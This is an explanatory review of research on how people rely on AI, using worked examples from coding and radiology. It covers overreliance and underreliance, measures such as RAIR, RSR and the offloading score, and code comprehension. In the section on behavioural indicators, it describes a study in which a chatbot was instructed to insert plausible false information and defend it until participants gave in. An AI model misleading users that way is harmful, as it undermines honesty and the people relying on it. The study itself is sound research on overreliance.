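# Appropriate and inappropriate reliance on AI: judging reliance together with its outcomes, such as code comprehension

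## Reliance, understanding and what it means to rely appropriately

A person relies on an AI system when they use its output or work in place of their own. A doctor who adopts a program's diagnosis relies on the program, and so does a software developer who submits code that a chat assistant wrote. Researchers have long tried to separate helpful from harmful reliance, most often by checking whether the machine was right when people followed it. A more recent approach is to measure both how much a person relied on the system and an outcome they wanted from the work, then interpret the two measurements together. Most of the direct evidence comes from software development, where that outcome is usually code comprehension, which is the ability to say what a piece of code does and why, and to find faults in it or change it.

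Suppose two developers, Ruth and Daniel, each build an appointments page for a clinic, with an AI assistant writing about 90% of the code. Both programs pass the same tests, and a reviewer finds them equally good. Three months later, the company that supplies the clinics' calendar changes its date format, and both pages begin showing appointments on the wrong day. Ruth knows that a single function in her program reads every date from the calendar, because she had asked the assistant why it put the date handling there and had then rewritten part of it. She fixes the page in a morning. Daniel doesn't know where his program reads dates, so he pastes the complaint into the assistant and gets a new version. The next day he learns that patients are getting their reminders twice, and he can't tell whether the new version is the cause.

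Neither a record of how much each of them used AI nor an inspection of their programs on the day they submitted them would show a difference. Using less AI would not by itself have helped Daniel, since a developer can type out every line from a tutorial and understand just as little. His lack of understanding might also have harmed nobody. If the page had served a one-day vaccination event and the clinic had then deleted it, he would have saved time and lost nothing that he or the clinic needed.

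*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a real case that resembles Daniel's. Student teams in an entrepreneurship course were building software products quickly, and by week eight one team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey went through the problem with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together. This is a teacher's recollection of one team, with no comparison team working without AI, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

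### Reliance needs a standard

Whether Daniel relied too much on AI depends on the standard used to judge him, which includes the goal his reliance should have served and how fully he needed to achieve it. Overreliance is relying on AI more than the standard allows. Underreliance is failing to use AI help that would have helped meet the standard. Reliance that meets the standard is called "appropriate" or "calibrated".

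Reliance can be judged by whether the AI's output is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice. In the definitions it collects, people overrely when they accept incorrect advice and underrely when they reject correct advice. By that standard, Daniel did not overrely, because the code was correct when he accepted it. It is also sound to say that he did overrely, if the standard is that he should understand his program well enough to maintain it.

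*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses another standard, comparing the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. By this standard, a doctor who accepts a slightly wrong AI answer instead of her own much worse one has acted sensibly, even though she has overrelied by the test of correctness. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field's concepts are still fragmented, which is a good reason to name the standard used whenever writing about "overreliance".

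Overreliance can be deliberate. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions across disciplines tend to agree that it is typically unintentional, but Storey points out that teams sometimes give up understanding on purpose to release a product quickly. Daniel may have made the same choice. If the clinic needed a page that he could maintain, his reliance exceeded the standard whether or not he did.

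### Where the ideas come from

The vocabulary comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing automation, and observed that false alarms commonly cause it.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of the equipment at risk.

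To explain such behaviour, Lee and See turned to trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their words, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They argue that beliefs about a machine shape trust, which shapes the intention to use the machine, but that people act on this intention only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up would take more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Daniel could have doubted the assistant throughout and used it anyway because the page was due on Friday. A questionnaire about trust would then have been a poor measure of his reliance.

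Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They mostly treated reliance as switching a system on or off, but acknowledged that it is often more graded. Those gradations matter in AI-assisted programming, where a developer may ask for a plan, copy one function, rewrite another and discard a third within an hour.

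Lee and See's benchmark, the capability of the machine, is harder to apply here. An assistant can be capable of writing an appointments page and still leave Daniel stuck when the date format changes. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI systems that explain their advice, also notes that Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance but did not define appropriate reliance, and that later definitions vary.

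### Three meanings of calibration

Writers on AI use the word calibration for several different matches, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An AI system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 60 per cent of the answers it marks as 60 per cent certain are right. Calibration is a property of the system, so one can check it without observing users. Designers can show the system's confidence by highlighting doubtful words or opening answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that such displays helped people catch errors in some experiments and made no significant difference in others.

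A person is calibrated when their confidence matches their own ability. According to Passi and colleagues, people who overestimate their own performance may ignore correct AI output, while people who underestimate it may accept output that is wrong. In programming, this ability includes understanding the code. Storey warns that a team can overestimate how well it understands its system, and such a team has little reason to go back and study the code.

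Reliance is calibrated when it matches a standard. Ruth and Daniel differ in this sense of calibration, which is the one discussed from here on. Good calibration in the other two senses does not guarantee it. Even if the assistant had attached an accurate probability to every suggestion, and Daniel had known that he did not understand his program, he would still have relied on the assistant too much for a clinic that needed a maintainable page.

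### Why understanding matters for code

A program can run even if its author doesn't understand it, but this causes problems when somebody has to change it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites earlier research showing that developers spend more time on comprehension than on any other activity, and that people who understand code incompletely tend to introduce errors when they modify it. Developers who write code themselves build a mental model of it as they work, but those who prompt an AI for the code may not. If they don't, they lose time later when they have to correct or extend the program, and they can lose more than they saved by using the AI.

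Several authors call this shortfall cognitive debt, by analogy with technical debt, an older term for the extra work that hurried or messy code creates later. Storey applies the term to a team that has gradually lost its shared understanding. Oertel and colleagues also define an individual version, in which one person understands a system too poorly to perform a specific task. Daniel has the individual kind, but only for the task of repairing the dates.

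Developers have a more immediate reason to understand the code because language models sometimes return code that is only partly correct, which the developer must then fix. As Storey notes, a product can pass its tests and still behave wrongly. To notice this, someone has to know what the program is meant to do and be able to follow what it actually does.

People also need this knowledge to supervise AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) separates the skills involved. Debugging lets people detect errors in AI-written code and work out why it fails. Code reading lets them verify the code before anyone uses it. Understanding the underlying concepts lets them judge whether the code uses a software library as intended. Shen and Tamkin expect low-level code writing, such as remembering the exact form of a command, to matter less as AI coding tools spread.

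Supervision is also becoming a larger part of the job. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) describes developers who increasingly review and direct the work of several coding agents, which are AI tools that edit and run code themselves. Code review used to be one way developers learned about each other's code. A practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) says that review has changed from "a conversation between developers" into the validation of generated code. If that experience is widespread, developers are gaining less understanding of code from review while more of their work depends on that understanding.

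How much a developer needs to understand is open to dispute. Storey acknowledges that large projects have never depended on one person who understands everything, and she reports that some people expect AI to take over more and more of the care of code. *Skills for the future software profession* envisages agents holding the knowledge of software engineering and people holding the knowledge of the organisation. On that view, it matters little that Daniel does not understand his date handling, provided that the assistant can fix it. But in the case of the duplicate reminders, somebody still had to recognise that the new version was wrong, and Daniel could not. The objection is therefore a reason to ask for less understanding, or a different kind, but not to ask for none.

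### The diagnosis in four steps

With understanding as the standard, a judgement about someone's reliance takes four steps.

1. Measure reliance. One instrument is the offloading score, an estimate of the fraction of workflow steps that an AI tool spared the person.
2. Measure an outcome. The outcome measure records what the work left behind, such as correct code, time saved or understanding. For understanding, a researcher can question people about how their own program works or ask them to find faults in it.
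3. Set an acceptable level of the outcome. This is a decision about what the person or their employer needs, and no measurement can make it for them.
4. Classify the person's reliance by reading both measurements against that level.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, carried out this procedure with freelance developers. They chose understanding as the outcome because poorly managed code makes software more expensive to develop and maintain later.

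Suppose Ruth and Daniel both have an offloading score of 0.6. Each answers ten questions about their own program, and the clinic regards five correct answers as enough. Ruth gets eight right and Daniel gets two, so her reliance counts as appropriate and his as overreliance, even though the amount of reliance was the same. Helen, who copied her program by hand from a tutorial, also gets two right. She used no AI, so she cannot have overrelied on it, but a test of understanding alone would not distinguish her from Daniel.

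Daniel's label is provisional because he might have scored two no matter how he wrote the program. A label can also depend on which outcome is used as the standard. A developer might avoid AI, answer nine questions correctly and deliver the page a week late. She relied appropriately if the standard is understanding, but she underrelied if the standard is speed and an assistant would have saved her the week. Padmakumar and colleagues expect such conflicts between productivity and understanding, and leave it to the people involved to decide which should take priority.

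## Judging reliance by whether the AI was right

Most research on AI advice considers reliance together with whether the person's final decision was correct, a simpler outcome than understanding. This suits questions that have a known answer. If a researcher already knows which X-rays show a fracture, she can check both a doctor's and an AI's answers and see what the doctor did when they disagreed.

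### Asking the same question twice

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Researchers first used this design, known as a judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used this design.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains why researchers need a person's first answer, given before she sees the AI's advice. If a doctor reports a fracture after the AI has reported one, she may have followed the advice or seen the fracture herself, and a researcher can tell which only from her first answer. The researcher can also use it to tell whether she took a mistake from the AI or would have made it anyway.

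The doctor's first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers label these cases in three ways, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
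| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
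| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In ten of the 22 experiments, researchers take the traditional view, comparing the AI's advice with the person's final answer and ignoring the person's initial answer. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, which covers only the four cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was initially right. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the other cases because, when the AI confirms what someone already thinks, nobody can observe whether that person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In the remaining two experiments, researchers take the dominance view and label every case by whether the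 AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

These labels can conflict. A doctor who starts out wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer shows "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If she and the AI are both wrong and she keeps her answer, this is overreliance in the traditional view, even though the advice didn't change her answer. Anyone comparing rates of overreliance between papers has to check which cases the researchers counted.

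### Counting the switches

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for the common measures. The agreement fraction and the switch fraction describe how much a person relied on the AI:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

Switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

Neither fraction depends on who was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore introduced relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

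RAIR = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

RSR = correct first answers kept ÷ cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. With correctness as the standard, a RAIR below 1 means the person sometimes underrelied on the AI, and an RSR below 1 means she sometimes overrelied on it.

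Suppose a radiologist, Miriam, checks 200 X-rays for fractures. At first, she and the AI agree on 140 of them, and both are right on 130 of those. On another 40, she is wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 30 of these, so her RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75. On the other 20, she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on 8 of these, so her RSR is 8/20, or 0.40. Her agreement fraction is 182/200, or 0.91, and her switch fraction is 42/60, or 0.70.

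Miriam's final answers are right on 168 X-rays, or 84%, compared with 75% before she saw the advice. A hospital that looked only at this nine-point gain in accuracy would probably not notice that she gave up her correct answer on 12 of the 20 X-rays where she was initially right and the AI was wrong. Such cases make up only a tenth of her X-rays, and they become rarer as an AI improves, so a poor RSR has little effect on overall accuracy.

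Her colleague Peter gives the same first answers and also finishes with 84% accuracy. He switches to 24 of the AI's 40 correct answers and keeps 14 of his own 20, so his RAIR is 0.60 and his RSR is 0.70. If a software update made the AI wrong more often and neither changed their habits, Miriam's accuracy would fall further than his.

Either score can also mislead when read without the other. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of about 0.70, which would seem good by itself. On yes-or-no questions, the two scores of a person who cannot tell good advice from bad add up to about 1. Miriam's scores add up to 1.15 and Peter's to 1.30.

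### What people do with the advice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

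Participants who saw only the verdict had an average RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. This means they switched on 30% of the occasions when the AI would have corrected them and on 28% of those when it would have misled them, which is hardly better than switching at random. They seem to have seldom changed their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong, though Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR of 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. The highlighting raised RAIR to 0.39, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and left RSR about the same, at 0.69. The switching rates were then 39% and 31%, so participants may have become slightly better at choosing when to switch.

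Neither group was significantly more accurate with the AI's advice than it had been alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would separately, which is called complementary performance. By that definition, neither group relied on the AI appropriately. The task may be part of the reason, since participants working alone were right about 55% of the time and so had little knowledge for judging the advice.

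He and colleagues gave 249 people logic puzzles with an AI that was right on four of every six. Participants who judged their own score accurately and those who underestimated it had similar switch fractions (0.53 and 0.50), but very different RSRs (0.41 and 0.67, respectively). Measuring only how often people switched would have missed this difference. Participants who overestimated their score switched much less, with a switch fraction of 0.32, and had a RAIR of only 0.27.

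These figures need some caution because the AI was wrong on only two puzzles in each set, so one person's RSR rests on two answers at most. He et al. also sorted people into groups by comparing their estimated and actual scores on the same puzzles, so anyone who did badly was more likely to count as an overestimator.

Both experiments used members of the public, which is typical. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they examined relied on laypeople or online crowd workers, and that about a third used a simulated AI. Online participants judging hotel reviews don't have a radiologist's training or professional reputation to lose.

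In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined six studies in which more than 300 medical staff diagnosed knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy recordings, saw an AI's opinion, and diagnosed again. The AI was about 80% accurate in the studies where its accuracy is given. When it contradicted the participants, they kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2 or 3.5 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). Their average score for appropriate reliance was 0.28, ranging from 0.17 for heart traces to 0.39 for spinal X-rays.

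Cabitza and colleagues narrow Parasuraman and Riley's terms to single decisions. "Disuse" is keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, and "misuse" is giving up a right diagnosis because of wrong advice. Misuse was rare. Disuse was more common in every study except the X-ray one, although in two of the other five the tendency towards it was too small to rule out chance. The tendency was strongest for knee scans, where the odds of keeping a wrong diagnosis were about six times the odds of switching to the AI's correct one. They conclude that safety research concentrates too much on overreliance.

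The score of 0.28 is a share of all cases, including those in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. When both were right, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the doctor's confidence then went up, so it does not count if the doctor was already certain. The score therefore does not mean that these doctors mishandled the advice in 72% of cases, and it cannot be compared with RAIR or RSR.

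The medical studies may also have exaggerated disuse, because they all had doctors answer before seeing the AI's opinion. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer first made their own participants less willing to change it. The finding that professionals often reject good advice is still the best available evidence that overreliance is not always the main danger, but doctors who see the AI's opinion straight away might behave differently.

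### How reliance and decision quality depend on each other

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study that other situation, in which a person sees the recommendation at once and either adheres to it or overrides it. For yes-or-no decisions, they connect this behaviour to accuracy with two equations, in which every term is a percentage of all the recommendations:

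AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overriding

Final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overriding

A person improves on the AI only if she overrides it correctly more often than wrongly.

They illustrate this with an AI that is right on seven of ten decisions. Someone who adheres to every recommendation will be 70% accurate, and someone who overrides them all will be 30% accurate. Someone who adheres to seven will be 100% accurate if those are the seven correct recommendations, but only 40% accurate if they include all three wrong ones. If she picks the seven at random, she will average 58%. Her adherence is 70% in all three cases, so it is a poor measure of how good her decisions are.

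Accuracy can be just as misleading without a measure of reliance. Suppose the person who picks recommendations at random adheres to nine instead of seven because of a new display. Her average accuracy rises from 58% to 66%, although she is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an explanation can appear to improve decisions only because it makes people adhere more. Someone who follows all seven correct recommendations and one of the wrong ones overrelies on the AI, but she is still 90% accurate, compared with the AI's 70%.

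The same caution applies to the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations in ordinary language raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw separate advice for each type of data. The researchers say these gains are not evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

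### Relying too much or at the wrong moments

The AI alone would have been right on 170 X-rays, and Miriam finished with 168 right, so it seems she should have followed it more. But 12 of her 22 mistakes on the X-rays where she and the AI initially disagreed came from following wrong advice, so it also seems she should have followed it less.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published experiments. They blame the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which mixes up how often a person follows the AI with how well she chooses when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. For Miriam, this is her switch fraction. They compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information,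 knows how reliable each source is, and always makes the choice with the best expected result. A person overrelies if her level is above the ideal and underrelies if it is below.

Suppose that 30 of Miriam's 60 disagreements with the AI involve sharp images and 30 involve blurred ones. The AI is right on all the sharp images. On the blurred ones, it is right 10 times and Miriam is right 20 times. An ideal reader who knew these rates would follow the AI on every sharp image and her own judgment on every blurred one, which would give her a reliance level of 0.50 and 50 correct answers out of 60. Miriam's level is 0.70, so she overrelies.

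Guo and colleagues next ask how well an ideal reader would do if she had to follow the AI as often as Miriam did, which was 42 times. She would follow it on the 30 sharp images and 12 of the blurred ones, and would get 46 right on average. Miriam got 38, which is 12 fewer than an ideal reader who could choose how often to follow the AI. Of those 12, 4 are due to Miriam following the AI too often and 8 to her following it on the wrong images.

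Guo and colleagues turn these gaps into fractions to compare results between experiments. Let R be the ideal score, Rm the ideal score at the person's own reliance level, and B the score the person actually achieved. The baseline, R0, is the higher of the scores that the AI and the person would each get alone. R − R0 is then the most that combining the two could add to the baseline.

Reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R0)

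Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ (R − R0)

With R = 50, Rm = 46, B = 38 and R0 = 40, Miriam has a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.8. Telling her to use the AI less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two. She would benefit more from learning that the AI does badly on blurred images.

This approach also accounts for how much a mistake matters. If Miriam and the AI were both guessing, every level of reliance would produce the same poor result, so the reliance loss would be zero, but a count of wrong switches would still make her look careless. Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments and found losses in each that the original interpretation had not explained. The framework is demanding to apply because the researcher needs to know each person's own answers and have enough data to work out what an ideal decision-maker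 would do. Real people will nearly always fall short of that ideal, so it is an upper limit and would be an unfair target for an individual doctor.

### Grading the result or the strategy

Even the ideal reader gets 10 of the 60 X-rays wrong, all blurred images on which she trusted herself and the AI happened to be right. Her RAIR is therefore 0.75, the same as Miriam's, and by the usual definition she underrelied ten times.

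Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" in more than one sense. They distinguish outcome-graded reliance, where a choice is judged by its result, from strategy-graded reliance, where it is judged by what the person could know at the time. The ideal reader underrelied ten times when graded by outcome and never when graded by strategy.

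Grading by outcome needs only an answer key, and it measures what matters to the patient, for whom a missed fracture is just as bad when the doctor's reasoning was sound. But it also rewards luck. A doctor who follows the AI on blurred images without looking at them gets credit whenever the AI is right, which is one time in three. Grading by strategy avoids this and is fairer for assessing or training an individual, but the researcher has to establish what the person could have known, including about herself.

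People differ a good deal in that self-knowledge. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 online participants to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, sometimes with an AI's estimate to help them. Among equally skilled participants, those with more accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more from the AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in that accuracy made the average gain 20% larger. Two equally skilled people can therefore differ in how well they decide whether to take the same advice.

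How much a person can know also depends on whether she can check the answer. Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they make checking possible. They give the example of a maze, where finding the way through may take a long time, but if an AI highlights a path, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't let a reader check the AI's answer in this way.

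Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the AI's explanation let people check its answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did just as well when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the results were published.

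### Why the method does not fit long coding sessions

Code, like the maze, can be easier to check than to produce. Daniel, the developer who could not repair his appointments page, could run the page and see that it worked, even though he could not have written it quickly himself. That was a reasonable check, so judging his strategy clears him of overreliance, as does judging whether the AI was right.

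Daniel's RAIR or RSR would be hard to calculate in any case, since both require a distinct piece of advice. Over an afternoon, he might ask for a plan, accept half of it, paste in a function, report an error and let the assistant rewrite three files. A researcher could treat every suggestion as a separate decision, but the suggestions are not independent, because accepting a design early determines much of the code that follows. Counting acceptances would also give renaming a variable the same weight as choosing how to handle dates. Raees and Papangelis note that the existing measures come mostly from tasks with a fixed right answer, where people accept or reject the AI's recommendation, and that the output of generative AI often has no single right answer.

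Daniel also has no first answer. To supply one, he would have to write the whole page himself before opening the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of using it. Writing the page would also teach him how the program works, so the measurement would change what the researcher wanted to study. For simpler tasks, Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting a person's first answer from data on people who worked without AI. For a program, the equivalent would be estimating all the steps Daniel would have taken on his own.

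Even if a researcher could calculate both scores and both were 1, they would not show whether Daniel knew where his program reads its dates.

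## Measuring how much of the work the AI does

Daniel never gave a first answer of his own, so a researcher has to study how he produced his program. She might count his prompts, time his use of the assistant, work out which lines it wrote, ask him how much he relied on it, or search a log of his clicks and keystrokes for signs of overreliance. The offloading score estimates the work he would have had to do without AI. It is the most thorough of these measures, but it has mainly been tested in one experiment with 40 developers, in which a much simpler count did nearly as well.

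### Prompts, minutes and lines of code

The number of prompts is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Daniel might get his whole page from three prompts, while a developer who designs her own program might ask 30 small questions about it and still do more of the work than he did. People also often choose AI for simple tasks even when using it is inefficient, as Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in three studies with 2,691 participants.

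Time spent with the tool has a similar weakness, because a developer who reads the AI's code carefully spends longer on it than one who pastes it in unread. Logs can also leave out much of the reading. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) examined how 21 programmers used GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed. They often accepted a suggestion before thinking it through, either to see it with code highlighting or to find out where it was leading. They took about 3 seconds on average to accept these suggestions, or 15 seconds including the checking they did afterwards.

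Accepting suggestions without checking them first also inflates acceptance rates. Programmers had a 53% chance of editing a suggestion they had accepted this way, compared with 18% for one they had checked first. The paper therefore recommends counting only suggestions that are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes.

A researcher can also measure how much of the finished program came from the AI. In most sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, so this measure often separates people into only two groups. Ruth and Daniel both took about 90% of their code from the assistant, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. It also leaves out help that produces no code. For example, a developer who types out a program from the AI's plan counts as having written all of it, even though the AI made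 the design decisions.

### Asking people

Developers can report things that no recording shows, such as whether they thought about a design before asking AI for it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a survey to ask people how much they use AI for each activity in their work and how much faster they work because of it (METR, 2026). They can answer the second question only by imagining the same work without AI.

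People find this difficult, and METR (2026) acknowledges in an update on its productivity research that such answers are hard to interpret and may be biased. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, so someone who says that AI did a lot for her may be describing how fast the work felt. A developer who has used an assistant every day for two years may no longer have a clear idea how she would manage without it.

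### Signs in the interaction log

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that tends to accompany overreliance. They asked 77 people to use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They had instructed the chatbot to include plausible false information. They judged reliance by correctness, scoring participants' overreliance by how far the false information affected their final answers.

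A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and checked which groups came mainly from people with high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

- People who overrelied more copied and pasted often, usually whole paragraphs that they did not edit.
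- They returned to the chatbot for each decision, while people who overrelied less read its answer once and then worked alone.
- They scrolled quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted long blocks there, while the others made small edits in particular places.
- Only people who overrelied less spent the first part of a task reading it closely, though in the article task this was clear only in the longer windows.
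- Some people who overrelied more paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then accepted it.

The last pattern is surprising because questioning an AI seems careful. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported disagreeing with the chatbot until it convinced them. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its mistakes, so the pattern may be less common with a system that corrects itself.

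Signs like these could be useful because software could detect them while a person is still working. But no pattern appeared in all three tasks, and none of the tasks involved programming. For example, a developer whose agent edits files directly has no reason to copy and paste. Liu and colleagues note that a tight deadline, low motivation or inexperience can produce the same behaviour, and that they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for some participant counts, such as 32 and 36 for the number of people who showed the copying pattern.

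### How to calculate an offloading score

Padmakumar and colleagues wanted to measure how much effort had moved from the person to the AI. They calculate the offloading score in five stages:

1. Record the work. Software logs every mouse and keyboard action and takes screenshots as the developer works.
2. Divide it into steps. A toolkit introduced in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* (2025) uses language models to turn the recording into a list of n steps. Each step is a recognisable piece of progress, such as sending a prompt or correcting a page's layout.
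3. Find the AI-assisted steps. A language model picks out the steps in which the developer used AI.
4. Estimate the alternative. For each AI-assisted step, the model lists the steps an average developer would have taken to reach the same point without AI. Its instructions are to keep these about the same size as the steps around them.
5. Compare the totals. The estimated steps replace the AI-assisted ones, which gives a counterfactual workflow of m steps.

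Offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

The score is the fraction of the counterfactual workflow that AI spared the developer. A score of 0 means that AI saved no steps, and a score close to 1 means that it saved nearly all of them.

Suppose the recording of Daniel's work shows ten steps. He did seven of them alone, including reading the clinic's requirements and opening the page in a browser. He used the assistant for the other three.

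| Part of the work | Steps Daniel took | Estimated steps without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work he did alone | 7 | 7 |
| Building the page | 1 | 7 |
| Connecting the calendar | 1 | 6 |
| Adding reminders | 1 | 5 |
| Total | n = 10 | m = 25 |

Daniel's offloading score is (25 − 10) ÷ 25, or 0.6. A count of his prompts would give 3, and the plain share of AI-assisted steps would be 30%.

### What people delegate and how they use it

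Two people who use AI in quite different ways can get the same score, so Padmakumar and colleagues add two labels to each AI-assisted step. The process label describes the kind of work the person handed over: planning, execution, feedback or coordination. They adapted these categories from a 1981 model of how people write. The output-use label describes what the person did with the result, which might be to reuse it directly, adapt it, question or debug it, or reject it.

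If Ruth also scored 0.6, the labels might still distinguish her from Daniel. Many of her steps would be planning followed by adaptation, and most of his would be execution followed by direct reuse.

A language model assigns the labels from the recorded steps, so the labels can miss learning that those steps don't show. Its instructions are to choose "reject" when nothing the person does next visibly draws on the AI's output, and not to assume any hidden learning. If Ruth had read the assistant's explanation of the date handling and moved on without changing anything, the model would probably have labelled the explanation as rejected, even if it was how she came to understand her program.

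To check the labels, Padmakumar and colleagues had two professional programmers label each of 100 steps for each kind of label. The model matched the human label on 80% of the process labels and 81% of the output-use labels. They call the human label the "majority" label, but don't explain how they chose it when the two programmers disagreed and there was no majority.

The figures for agreement between the programmers also contain an error or an omission. The programmers agreed on 78% of the process labels and 84% of the output-use labels, for which the paper gives Cohen's kappa values of 0.803 and 0.854. Kappa discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

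Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Unweighted kappa can't be higher than the observed agreement. If all four labels were equally common, 78% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.71. Some weighted versions count near misses as partial agreement and can exceed raw agreement, but the paper doesn't mention using one, and the process labels have no natural order. The agreement may still be reasonable, but we can't tell from these numbers how good it is.

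### The time-pressure experiment

Nobody knows how much a given developer relied on AI, so the score can't be checked against a correct value. Padmakumar and colleagues instead created two conditions in which reliance should differ. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher for developers in a hurry.

The researchers hired 40 developers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Each developer built one of four small web applications: a timer that suggests breaks, a recipe finder, a board for arranging pictures, or a project planner. Half had one hour and half had four. All of them could use any AI tools they liked. The researchers had replaced four other recruits for reasons such as finishing in under ten minutes or not using AI at all.

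In the table below, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the time limit had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Average for each group | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that were AI-assisted | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
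| Share of code traced to AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Mental demand, as rated by the developer | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

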